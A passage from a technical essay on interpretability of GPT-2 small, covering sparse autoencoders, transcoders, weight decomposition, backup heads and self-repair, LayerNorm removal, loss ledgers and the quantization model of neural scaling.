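*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) gives an example of a program that passes because the model doesn't need it. The researchers replaced the attention mechanisms of two heads, L7H11 and L9H0, in a model of GPT-2's size with programs that use only token identities and positions. They accepted a program only if it gave exactly the required behaviour on their task data. They then trained the rest of the model to work with the programs, and eventually it gave all the right answers with an acceptable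 perplexity. But removing both programs didn't change its answers, presumably because the rest of the model had learned to do the task without them.

The programs of Hayes and colleagues also leave most of the model unchanged. They determine which positions a head attends to, but the original weights still determine what it copies from those positions and what it adds to the residual stream. The programs for 36 heads replace query and key matrices containing about 3.5 million weights, or 3 percent of GPT-2 small's parameters. Programs for all 144 heads would replace only 11 percent.

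The code is readable, but the programs can call spaCy, a language-processing library whose grammatical parser is a trained statistical model. A reader can easily understand a line such as "attend to the subject of the verb" without understanding how the parser finds the subject.

The choice of text probably helps too, because the researchers measured perplexity on the same type of simple stories that Claude saw while writing the programs. They also tested the altered models on six sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday situations, and found no significant decline after replacing up to 30 or 40 percent of the heads. But multiple-choice accuracy is a coarse measure for a model as weak as GPT-2 small, and the loss on OpenWebText would be more informative.

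### Sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in a residual stream vector rarely mean anything to a person. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the vector as a combination of a few features from a much larger dictionary:

features = max(0, W_enc × stream vector + b_enc)

reconstruction = W_dec × features + b_dec

Training adjusts the two matrices and the two constant vectors to reduce the following sum:

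squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction + λ × sum of the features

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second pushes most features to zero, so a larger λ leaves fewer active features but makes the reconstruction worse.

In early 2024, Joseph Bloom published 12 autoencoders for GPT-2 small in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Each has about 25,000 features and was trained on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText. One feature at layer 2 promotes the first names of presidents, and another at layer 5 seems to activate on short passages of thanks or apology.

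Bloom tested them by replacing the stream at one layer with its reconstruction and measuring the loss. The last two columns convert the results into loss recovered, using the original loss of 3.3 nats and the illustrative bigram loss of 5.5:

| Layer | Active features per token | Variance explained | Loss (nats) | Recovered from uniform guessing | Recovered from bigrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
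| 0 | 12 | 99.2% | 3.32 | >99% | 99% |
| 1 | 15 | 98.4% | 3.33 | >99% | 99% |
| 2 | 19 | 98.1% | 3.37 | 99% | 97% |
| 3 | 26 | 97.0% | 3.48 | 98% | 92% |
| 4 | 33 | 95.8% | 3.44 | 98% | 94% |
| 5 | 44 | 94.9% | 3.45 | 98% | 93% |
| 6 | 50 | 93.9% | 3.44 | 98% | 94% |
| 7 | 57 | 93.1% | 3.45 | 98% | 93% |
| 8 | 65 | 92.6% | 3.45 | 98% | 93% |
| 9 | 71 | 92.1% | 3.45 | 98% | 93% |
| 10 | 54 | 91.1% | 3.52 | 97% | 90% |
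| 11 | 59 | 93.3% | 3.57 | 96% | 88% |

For layer 11, the two calculations are (10.82 − 3.57) / (10.82 − 3.3), or 7.25 / 7.52, and (5.5 − 3.57) / (5.5 − 3.3), or 1.93 / 2.2. Bloom gives the original loss to only one decimal place, so the small increases at the first layers are uncertain.

On the invented training curve used earlier, a loss of 3.57 nats corresponds to only 28 percent of the training compute. Gao and colleagues reported a lower figure, 10 percent, for GPT-4 with an autoencoder of 16 million features at a single layer.

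Even the high percentages fall short of an explanation of the model. With the autoencoder at layer 8 in place, GPT-2 small computes its residual stream as usual up to that point, the autoencoder reconstructs the result, and the remaining layers run on the reconstruction. All of the original weights are still in use. The loss of 3.45 nats shows that about 65 features per token preserve most of the information the later layers need, but not how the earlier layers produced it or what the later layers do with it.

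No one fully understands the features either. The 12 autoencoders have about 300,000 of them, and Bloom had looked closely at only some when publishing them. Automated methods can score far more, usually by having a language model describe each feature and checking whether the description predicts when the feature is active. But *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that these scores, like reconstruction scores, were often similar for autoencoders trained on trained Pythia models and on randomly initialised ones, which have learned nothing. A readable feature may therefore reflect patterns in the text or the autoencoder's training rather than something the model learned to compute.

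### Errors larger than random ones

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, found an apparently more serious problem with Bloom's autoencoders. Gurnee compared each stream vector's reconstruction with a random vector at the same distance from the original. The reconstruction changed GPT-2 small's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vector did, measured by KL divergence, and raised the loss 2 to 4 times as much.

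When Gurnee replaced the vector at only one token, the divergence was still more than twice as large as with a random error. So the larger divergence can't be only because errors at different tokens reinforce each other when random errors don't.

Another explanation is that the comparison was unfair. In a space with 768 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to most of the directions that later layers read, so a random error has little effect on those layers. An autoencoder's errors are more likely to involve information that the model uses. For example, the autoencoder might leave out a weak feature.

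Later experiments supported this second explanation. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that GPT-2 is more sensitive to a change towards another real activation than to a change in a random direction. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) chose better random directions for comparison and found that the autoencoders' errors no longer did unusually large damage. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also describes the original effect as disappearing with a different random baseline.

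So Gurnee's result is no longer good evidence that autoencoders fail in some strange way. It doesn't lower their losses, but it helps explain why the size of an error is a poor guide to how much it raises the loss. In Bloom's table, the autoencoder at layer 3 explains 97 percent of the variance and the one at layer 9 only 92 percent, yet the loss is slightly higher at layer 3.

### Cross-layer transcoders

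An autoencoder replaces a value that the model has already computed, while a transcoder replaces the computation itself. The transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, using a small number of active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature computed from the input at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained such a transcoder for GPT-2 small on 100 million tokens of FineWeb, a collection of web text. It has 49,152 features per layer, or 589,824 in total. The best version averaged 79 active features and had a token accuracy of 59 percent.

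The 59 percent accuracy probably measures how often the altered model's top prediction matches GPT-2 small's. Goodfire calls the figure consistent with *Circuit Tracing*, in which Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model with transcoders in place of its MLPs gave the same top token as the original. The figure almost certainly isn't the share of actual next tokens that the altered model predicts correctly, because GPT-2 small itself predicts fewer than 59 percent correctly on web text.

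If so, the altered model's most likely token differs from GPT-2 small's 41 percent of the time. Some of these differences may be harmless, since two tokens can have almost equal probabilities. As with Nguyen's n-gram rules, we can't convert the agreement rate into loss recovered. Goodfire would have to run the altered model on ordinary text and report its loss in nats.

The transcoder replaces all 12 MLPs, which hold almost half of GPT-2 small's parameters, so it covers much more of the model than the attention programs do. But it has about 3.4 billion parameters, 27 times as many as GPT-2 small and 60 times as many as the MLPs. Each feature has one vector of 768 numbers for reading and another for each layer it writes to. Only a small fraction of the features are active on any one token, so a single prediction can still be fairly easy to trace, but a full account of the MLPs would require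 interpreting every feature that matters on some text.

Transcoders leave the attention heads in their original form. When researchers use a transcoder to trace a prediction, they usually hold the attention patterns fixed, so the resulting graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why a head attended where it did. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged on the Transformer Circuits Thread that this omission makes the graphs useless for many prompts, because where heads attend is often the crux of the computation.

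Goodfire tested the transcoder on the greater-than task, using the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Several of the most influential features promoted larger numbers. One of them, at layer 8, promoted endings above 12, especially those above 60. But its effect didn't clearly depend on the starting year, so it could promote "62" even when the war started in 1790. Another was active only for starting years between 1706 and 1714. The MLP neurons that Hanna and colleagues found show a clearer greater-than pattern across all the years.

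These differences may arise partly because Goodfire selected features using a single prompt about 1711, whereas Hanna and colleagues averaged over many prompts. A transcoder could also produce roughly the right answer by combining many narrow features even if the original neurons use a more general rule, because it is trained to match the MLPs' outputs, not the way they compute them.

For this analysis, Goodfire used a version of the altered model that adds back the transcoder's errors, which are the exact differences between the transcoder's outputs and those of the real MLPs. This version therefore reproduces the original MLP outputs. It is useful for studying a single prompt, but its loss is not evidence that the features are sufficient. Testing that requires measuring the loss without the error terms.

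### Replacing several layers together

Bloom's table gives the loss with one autoencoder in place at a time. If the 12 increases were additive, using all the autoencoders together would raise the loss by 1.67 nats, to about 4.97. That would recover 78 percent of the loss measured from uniform guessing, but only 24 percent measured from the illustrative bigram model.

The separate increases in loss don't have to sum to the combined increase, because each autoencoder after the first receives a stream that another has already changed. In the "Nathan" example, an autoencoder might drop the information that "N" came just before "athan". Induction heads in later layers then couldn't use it, and no later autoencoder could restore it. If the first autoencoder distorts the information instead, the next one may represent it with the wrong features, because it was trained only on normal streams. But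 two autoencoders might both drop the same information, in which case the second does no further damage.

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, measured the overall effect in two larger models, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-9B. They compared the damage from several replacements together with the damage from each alone:

interaction = rise in loss with all the replacements − sum of the rises with one replacement at a time

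With ordinary autoencoders at four layers of Pythia, the interaction was strongly negative, meaning the combined damage was well below the sum of the individual damages. This suggests that 1.67 nats may be too pessimistic an estimate for GPT-2 small, but that is far from certain because the models and autoencoders differ, and replacing all 12 layers is a harder test than replacing four.

Replacing several layers together can cause a very large increase in loss, even when it is smaller than the sum of the increases from replacing each layer alone. Replacing four to seven of Gemma's 42 layers raised the loss by 1.59 to 2.37 nats, depending on which layers the researchers chose.

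Poduval and colleagues tried to reduce the increase in loss by changing what each autoencoder learns. Much of the stream at a later layer is a linear function of the stream at an earlier one, because the layers in between only add to it. They fitted this function first, then trained the later autoencoder only on the part the function did not predict. In Gemma, this cut the increase in loss roughly in half, to between 0.74 and 1.09 nats. In Pythia, it helped when each autoencoder could use 160 or 320 features per token, but ordinary autoencoders did better with very few features.

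The new autoencoders explained less of the variance in the residual stream than the ordinary ones but kept the model's loss closer to its original value. This is another reason not to judge a substitute by its reconstruction error.

The researchers also ran the test with every autoencoder receiving the stream from an intact copy of Gemma, and the loss rose by only 0.03 to 0.06 nats. Most of the increase in loss in the realistic test therefore came from passing each substitute's output to the next.

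The result with clean inputs is a poor guide to how much of a model the substitutes can replace, because the intact model has to keep running alongside them to supply those inputs. For ordinary autoencoders on the residual stream, it hardly tests several replacements together, because the last autoencoder overwrites the whole stream with a reconstruction of its clean value and erases any effect of the earlier ones. A loss quoted for a model with many substitutes is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what inputs the substitutes received.

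### Splitting the weights into simpler pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues avoid inserting foreign parts. They split each of a model's weight matrices into simpler pieces, and then look for the pieces that a particular prediction needs:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece measures how far the incoming vector points in the direction v and adds a corresponding amount of u to the output. Δ is whatever the pieces leave out, so the pieces and Δ always sum exactly to the original matrix. Training is designed to keep Δ small.

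A separate neural network estimates each piece's importance at each token on a scale from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 0 should be able to run at any strength from zero to full without changing the model's predictions. A piece with an importance of 0.6 may vary between 60 percent and full strength, and one with an importance of 1 has to stay at full strength.

There are too many combinations of strengths to try them all, so training uses random ones, along with an adversary that searches for the combination that changes the predictions most. Without these tests, two pieces that cancel each other out could look unimportant, because removing both leaves the prediction unchanged even though removing only one would change it. Other terms in the training objective favour using few pieces per token and pieces that each matter on few tokens.

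Bushnaq and colleagues ran their experiment on a transformer smaller than GPT-2 small, with four layers and 67 million parameters, which they trained on part of the Pile. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into pieces. Of the 9,972 pieces that were ever used, an average of 205, or 2.1 percent, mattered at any one token. They didn't split the embeddings, which hold more than half of the model's parameters.

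The next table shows the loss when the model runs on these pieces without Δ. Bushnaq and colleagues reported the losses and compute figures, and the third column adds the loss recovered from uniform guessing:

| Pieces in use | Loss (nats) | Recovered from uniform guessing | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 99.9% | 82.4% |
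| Random strength between importance and 1 | 2.84 | 98.4% | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 97.2% | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 97.0% | 11.3% |
| Every piece at a strength equal to its importance | 2.99 | 96.6% | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 96.2% | 8.0% |

The 82.4 percent means that the pieces add up to nearly the original matrices. It doesn't measure how much of the model the method explains, because every piece runs on every token and no smaller set has been selected.

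The test with random strengths is also somewhat lenient. A piece with an importance of 0 still runs at half strength on average, so much of the supposedly irrelevant computation is still present. The fourth row shows the result of removing every piece with zero importance, which more directly tests the claim that about 205 pieces are enough for a given token. The model then performs like one that has done about 12 percent of its training.

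That result is better than a comparison with the 10 percent for GPT-4 may suggest, because it covers all the attention and MLP matrices together instead of the activations at one layer. But the models are too different for the two figures to show which method would do better on GPT-2 small.

Like the attention programs, the method has an opaque step. The network that estimates importance selects which pieces to keep, but it doesn't show why they matter. Choosing 205 pieces out of 9,972 could in principle convey more than 1,400 bits at each token, while specifying the next token takes about 16, so the choice could carry an answer that the pieces don't compute. The random and adversarial tests make this harder by repeatedly switching unimportant pieces back on. But a description of the model's algorithm would also have to include a rule for when each piece is needed.

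Researchers can already describe some of the pieces. For example, one piece of a query matrix is active on certain linking verbs and works with a piece of a key matrix to detect "it" followed by such a verb. Bushnaq and colleagues also used what they had learned about some pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. This edit is better evidence of understanding than a low loss, although it concerns a small part of the model.

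The researchers compared the pieces with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs with each in turn. For the same number of active parts, the model had a lower loss with the pieces than with the transcoders. But the pieces were trained to preserve the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to imitate MLP outputs. The pieces no longer had a clear advantage when the researchers trained and tested both methods on matching objectives.

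The adversary also exposed a weakness. It may change only the strengths that the method allows to vary, so a perfect set of pieces would leave the predictions unchanged:

| Steps the adversary takes | KL divergence from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Uniform guessing could never have a divergence above 10.83 nats, so after 160 steps the altered model is much worse than uniform guessing. Some combinations of supposedly irrelevant pieces clearly matter. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to an adversary might not be desirable, and such combinations may be very rare in practice. Still, the claim that the other pieces don't matter holds only for typical combinations.

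Other researchers have applied an earlier version of the method to a single layer of GPT-2 small. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, nobody who applied that version has measured how well the predictions hold up against an adversary.

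## Adding up the contributions and describing the remainder

Even if researchers had measured how much each known mechanism reduces GPT-2 small's loss on the same text, they couldn't add the figures to get a total, because two mechanisms together can reduce loss by much less, or by more, than the sum of their separate reductions.

### Why the savings don't add up

Every part of the model adds its output to the residual stream, so the parts' direct contributions to the logits also add up, apart from the effect of the final normalisation. The surprisal of a token depends on the logits in a less convenient way:

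surprisal = ln Σ exp(logit of w) − logit of the actual next token

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. A mechanism's effect on the first term depends on how the other mechanisms have already changed the logits of the competing tokens.

Suppose that only "Mary" and "John" are possible, with equal logits, and "Mary" comes next. Its surprisal is 0.69 nats. A mechanism that raises the logit of "Mary" by 2 lowers the surprisal by 0.57 nats, to 0.13. A second mechanism with the same effect would also lower it by 0.57 nats on its own. Together they lower it to 0.02, a reduction of 0.67 nats instead of 1.13.

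Mechanisms that rule out different wrong answers reduce the loss by more together than the sum of their separate reductions. If "Mary", "John" and "the" are the only candidates and start out equally likely, the surprisal of "Mary" is 1.10 nats. Ruling out only "John" or only "the" reduces it by 0.41 nats, but ruling out both reduces it by the full 1.10.

Balogh found a small effect of this second type in GPT-2 small's last MLP by setting groups of neurons to zero and measuring perplexity on WikiText-103. The last column converts the results to nats:

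| Neurons set to zero | Number | Perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31.79 | |
| Core | 5 | 31.86 | 0.002 |
| Differentiators | 10 | 32.20 | 0.013 |
| Specialists | 5 | 31.69 | −0.003 |
| All three groups | 20 | 32.44 | 0.020 |

Zeroing the 20 neurons one at a time gives loss increases that sum to 0.012 nats, but zeroing them all together raises the loss by 0.020 nats. None of these neurons feeds another, and no later layer depends on their output, so the extra 0.008 nats must come from the final normalisation and softmax.

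### Backup heads

Removing a part in an earlier layer can also change what later parts do. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers in GPT-2 small's name circuit, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. If we measured contributions by removal, the name movers would seem to contribute almost nothing to a task they normally perform.

*Copy Suppression* describes two ways in which later heads compensate for removing the name movers. The negative heads suppress "Mary" in response to the name movers' prediction of it, so they suppress it less when the name movers are gone. The name movers' output also normally keeps the backup heads from attending to "Mary", and removing that output lets them attend to the name and copy it.

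This kind of compensation isn't limited to sentences about names. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced the outputs of single heads with their outputs on other text, in several models including GPT-2 small. They compared the change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's direct contribution to it:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution

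If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. This self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers on ordinary text, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. The model sometimes did better without the head.

Some self-repair doesn't involve a backup at all. GPT-2's normalisation step, LayerNorm, divides the residual stream by its standard deviation. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the removed head contributed 0.5 of it, and the remaining stream is scaled up by 2 percent:

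change in the logit = 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21

More than half of the head's contribution appears to have been replaced, although no other part has changed its behavior. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, but treat this as a rough indication.

They also found neurons that partly cancel an earlier head's output and stop doing so when the head is removed. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and later neurons subtract 0.7 in response, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3. That drop fairly measures the head's contribution, whereas a similarly small drop would understate the importance of a head that has a true backup.

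It makes sense to enter true backups in the ledger together with the heads they replace. The entry would be "copying the right name", and its value would be the loss that the name movers and backup heads save as a group.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

LayerNorm's part in this problem is avoidable. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed it from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation with a fixed average, one LayerNorm step at a time, and fine-tuned the model on OpenWebText as they went. For GPT-2 small, this took 300 training steps. They also fine-tuned a copy that kept LayerNorm:

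| GPT-2 small | Loss on OpenWebText (nats) | Loss on the filtered Pile (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.101 | 2.790 |
| Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | 3.013 | 2.811 |
| Fine-tuned without LayerNorm | 3.080 | 2.876 |

The filtered Pile leaves out sequences containing tokens that never appear in OpenWebText.

Without LayerNorm, each head's direct contribution to a logit can be computed exactly and doesn't depend on the other heads. In the original model, researchers usually approximate this contribution by holding the normalisation scale fixed. Baroni and colleagues found that the average error of this approximation was 49 percent of the average size of the true effect in the original model, and zero in the model without LayerNorm.

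Even without LayerNorm, the loss isn't a sum of separate contributions from each part, because softmax remains and later heads and MLPs depend nonlinearly on earlier ones. Attribution patching, which uses a linear approximation to estimate the effect of swapping an internal value, was no more accurate with LayerNorm removed. Baroni and colleagues suggest that its errors come mainly from the model's other nonlinear steps.

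A breakdown of the loss for the model without LayerNorm would also describe a somewhat different network. Its loss on OpenWebText is 0.067 nats higher than that of the fine-tuned copy with LayerNorm, a gap more than six times the loss reduction from the direct effect of the copy-suppression head L10H7. In GPT-2 medium, removing LayerNorm made the predictions overconfident and eliminated the effect of neurons that normally regulate confidence. Anyone using these models to study the originals should check that removing LayerNorm preserved the mechanism in question.

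### A worked ledger

Suppose a baseline has a loss of 5.5 nats. Adding mechanism A reduces it to 4.5, adding B instead reduces it to 4.7, and adding both reduces it to 4.2. The full model has a loss of 3.3, so the gap to explain is 2.2 nats.

A saves 1.0 nat if it comes first, but only 0.5 if B is already there (4.7 − 4.2). B likewise saves 0.8 or 0.3:

| | Added first | Added second | Average | Average as a share of the gap |
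|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 34% |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 25% |
| Sum | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.30 | 59% |

Only the averages sum to the 1.3 nats by which A and B together reduce the loss. The first column sums to 82 percent of the gap, and the second sums to 36 percent.

Averaging a mechanism's contribution over every possible order gives its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. With ten mechanisms, this requires measuring the loss for 1,024 combinations. For a larger inventory, researchers would need to sample orders at random. Each mechanism's share depends on how researchers divide the mechanisms. Splitting A into two entries could change B's share, but the total would stay at 59 percent, so the total is more reliable.

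This total also depends on starting from the baseline. Suppose that removing A and B from the full model raises its loss only from 3.3 to 4.0 nats, because other parts can partly compensate. By that measure, A and B account for 0.7 nats, or 32 percent of the gap. The 59 percent measures how much they lower the loss without the rest of the model, while the 32 percent measures how much removing them from the full model raises it.

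### Building up from bigrams

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes parts that are all necessary as an AND gate, and parts that can each do the job alone as an OR gate. Removal finds all the parts of an AND gate but can miss parts of an OR gate, such as name movers and their backups. Build-up, which restores parts one at a time, finds all the parts of an OR gate but can miss parts of an AND gate.

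Chang and Bergen favour building up because a circuit tested inside the full model may rely on computation in unexplained parts. They propose starting from the bigram subnetwork, which has a simple, known behaviour on every input. A circuit passes their sufficiency test if adding it to the subnetwork adds the behaviour it is supposed to perform. The subnetwork doesn't have to contain every part of the model that can predict bigrams.

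For GPT-2 small, a build-up could go as follows:

1. Set aside some OpenWebText passages of 1,024 tokens. Measure the loss of single-token frequencies, a smoothed bigram table and the intact model on them.
2. Run the bigram subnetwork by itself and record the surprisal of every token.
3. Choose a mechanism and write down which tokens it should help to predict. Add it to the subnetwork, along with any parts it needs to read from.
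4. Measure the loss again and check whether the savings fall on the predicted tokens.
5. Replace the mechanism with a random set of weights of the same size and type, and compare the savings.
6. Put the mechanism back and repeat steps 3 to 5 for the next one, until none are left.
7. Repeat the build-up in several random orders and average each mechanism's savings.
8. Remove the same mechanisms from the intact model, separately and together, to look for backups.

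Step 3 is the hardest. An attention head has about 197,000 weights, so the five clearest induction heads and previous-token head L4H11 together have about 1.2 million, more than the 904,866 active weights in the sparse bigram subnetwork. Restoring whole heads also counts everything else those heads do as induction, so a stricter version would add only the part of each head's behaviour that the explanation describes.

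The heads may also fail because they lack suitable inputs. They learned to read the output of the complete first MLP, most of which is missing from the subnetwork. Restoring that MLP might make induction work, but it would also improve many predictions that nobody has explained. The ledger would have to list this improvement separately as unexplained.

The order in which researchers add mechanisms also matters for copy suppression. L10H7 corrects overconfident copying, so it would have little to correct if they added it before the heads that copy.

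### Sorting what is left

In the worked ledger, 0.9 nats of the model's advantage remain unexplained after adding A and B. To see where this comes from, researchers can calculate the unsaved loss on each token:

unsaved loss = surprisal under the explanation − surprisal under the full model

The 0.9 nats is the average over all tokens. Sorting by the model's own surprisal instead would mostly bring up tokens that the model can't predict either, such as a character's name at its first mention.

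Nobody has published such a list for a full inventory of GPT-2 small's mechanisms. The next table uses invented values to show the kinds of predictions likely to appear if the inventory contains bigrams, induction and the named circuits:

| Kind | Text so far | Next token | Explanation (nats) | Full model (nats) | Unsaved (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | The Eiffel Tower is in the city of | Paris | 4.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
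| Topic and style | (In an article about sailing) She repaired the | boat | 6.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Syntax over distance | The keys to the old cabinet | are | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Rare idiom | by hook or by | crook | 7.5 | 0.4 | 7.1 |
| Code and formatting | print(total | ) | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

The idiom would be near the top of the list but might add very little to the total. If rare idioms have an unsaved loss of 7 nats on one token in 10,000, they account for 0.0007 of the 0.9 nats. If tokens that depend on topic make up 30 percent of the text and have an average unsaved loss of 0.3 nats, they account for 0.09 nats, over a hundred times as much. Researchers should therefore rank kinds of tokens by total unsaved loss as well as listing the most striking examples.

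They also shouldn't estimate that total from the top of the list, where positions the model predicted correctly are overrepresented. As with the name circuit, they should define each pattern by the preceding text alone and average over all matching positions in new text.

### The quantization model

The list might get shorter quickly as researchers explain more patterns, or it might go on almost indefinitely. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, developed a theory that predicts a very long tail. They suggest that a model's abilities consist of discrete skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, which it either has or hasn't learned. Training picks up the most useful ones first, and how often text calls for each one follows a power law:

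frequency of the kth quantum ∝ 1 / k^(α + 1)

If each token depends on one quantum and every quantum saves the same amount when it applies, the loss after learning the first n quanta is:

loss = floor + constant / n^α

Many abrupt improvements therefore average out to a smooth scaling law. Michaud and colleagues confirmed that this can happen in networks trained on hundreds of artificial subtasks whose frequencies follow a power law. They also measured an α of 0.083 across six Pythia language models of different sizes.

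Such a low α has discouraging implications for a ledger. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model has learned one million quanta and researchers explain them in order of frequency:

| Share of the model's improvement explained | Quanta needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 100 |
| 66% | about 1,000 |
| 90% | about 83,000 |
| 99% | about 760,000 |

Under these assumptions, early progress says little about how hard it would be to reach the 99 percent that Greenblatt proposed.

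To look for real quanta, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats. For each token, they calculated the gradient, which describes how small changes to each of the model's weights would affect its loss on that token. If two predictions rely on the same weights, their gradients should be similar. They then used an algorithm to group tokens with similar gradients into as many as several hundred clusters.

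Many clusters made sense. Most contained predictions of a single token for a consistent reason, though one contained predictions of the next number in a sequence. In a model trained on TinyStories, one cluster contained predictions of "time" after "Once upon a", and another contained predictions of a comma after an opening phrase such as "One day". Michaud and colleagues did not run the method on GPT-2 small.

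The cluster sizes fell roughly as a power law with a slope of −1.24, while the theory predicts −1.08 for an α of 0.083. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result fits the theory but doesn't test it strictly. On artificial data with a true slope of −1.4, the method gave about −1.1.

The sample is also a poor guide to the remainder because it contains only tokens that the model predicted almost perfectly. It leaves out many tokens that induction could predict, partly because the method did not reliably group them together. The method can therefore miss induction, one of the best-known general mechanisms in language models, and it could miss others too.

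### Evidence since 2023

The best new evidence for discrete learning comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They followed the losses of individual tokens in more than 110 training runs of models with up to 6 billion parameters. A typical token's loss stayed roughly level, dropped over a fairly short period, then levelled off. The drop came at a similar time in runs with different random seeds. The number of tokens learned at each point followed a power law, which was enough to reproduce most of the overall loss curve's shape.

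Giving more weight to text whose tokens were about to become learnable also made the loss fall 11 percent faster. But Wang, Yang and colleagues fitted a single S-shaped curve to each token, which picks out the main drop in its loss and can smooth over smaller ones. Their results cover only when a model learns a token, so two tokens learned at the same time could depend on one shared computation or two separate ones.

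Michaud and colleagues found that most tokens improve at several model sizes, which they interpreted as several quanta contributing to one prediction. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) offers some support for this interpretation. The researchers split each token's loss into components and found sudden improvements in some components even where the token's total loss fell smoothly. Clustering the total losses revealed only one fairly simple skill, completing multi-token nouns.

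*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) also gives a theoretical reason to expect power-law skills, deriving them from a mathematical model of how data form clusters. In this account, though, a network learns many quanta gradually and in parallel. The paper describes a second possibility, in which the data form one large, continuous structure that a network approximates more and more closely. Scaling would then follow a power law without any separate skills to list.

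*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses quanta to derive a joint scaling law for model size and the amount of unique data. This makes the theory more useful, but a good fit to total loss wouldn't prove that the quanta exist.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticizes the assumption that quanta are independent, pointing out that the theory typically treats skills as separate additions and largely ignores how some build on others. Michaud and colleagues had raised the same problem themselves. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) responds by ordering quanta so that a network must learn some before it can learn others. If that is right, the value of an entry in the ledger depends on which of its prerequisites are already present, as the value of an induction head depends on previous-token heads.

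Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, instead explain scaling through interference between features. Language models represent more features than they have dimensions (superposition), so the features interfere with each other, and wider models have more room to reduce the interference. In their analysis, theories based on discrete skills match only the case where models have little superposition. They think strong superposition is probably closer to real language models. Part of GPT-2 small's advantage over a much smaller model could then come from representing the same features with less interference, which a list of skills would not capture.

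### Many small rules or a few general computations

A long list of unexplained tokens could arise because GPT-2 small has a very large number of separate rules, each useful in a few contexts. It could also arise from a few general computations that researchers haven't recognised, whose effects look unrelated when sorted by predicted token.

Repeated text shows how easily one general mechanism could look like many separate rules. Someone who didn't know about induction might list "athan" after "N" in one story, "Dursley" after "Mrs" in another, and thousands of similar rules, but two attention heads working together can produce the basic version of all of them.

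There is also some evidence for narrow rules, such as the feature in Goodfire's transcoder that responded only to a few starting years. But the original neurons may still implement a more general rule. Balogh could not interpret many of the neurons in the last MLP, but this is also inconclusive, since a group of neurons can carry out a simple computation that isn't visible in any one of them.

Subject-verb agreement would be a good test case. After "The keys to the old cabinet", GPT-2 small might find the main noun, determine that it is plural and raise the logit of "are". Or it might have learned separate associations for "keys", "doors" and many other nouns.

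Researchers could test this with made-up nouns that only the earlier text shows to be plural, as in "These dax are heavy. The dax near the cabinet". A general computation could still favour "are", but rules for particular nouns would not apply. If the model did not favour "are", the result would be less informative, because a general computation might also fail to recognise the unfamiliar noun.

In a second test, researchers would use half of the nouns to find the parts of the model responsible for agreement, then remove those parts and measure the loss on sentences with the other half. If agreement relies on a shared mechanism, the loss should rise about as much on the new nouns as on the first half, but not on similar sentences where agreement doesn't matter. If each noun has its own rule, the loss should rise mostly on the first half. Researchers would also need to remove possible backups,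 or a shared mechanism could look unimportant.

Training checkpoints could provide further evidence. If agreement improved at the same time for common and rare nouns, that would suggest a shared computation, whereas separate rules should appear earlier for common nouns. This test would have to use a retrained replica of GPT-2 small, which may have learned agreement differently from the original.

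Some of the remainder probably combines a general procedure with stored facts. To predict "Paris" after a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, a model could use the same lookup procedure that it uses for thousands of other facts, but it must also have stored this one. Discovering the procedure would explain a great deal about how the model works, but an explanation would recover the associated loss only if it also included the stored facts. The list of facts could be very long even if the procedure is simple.
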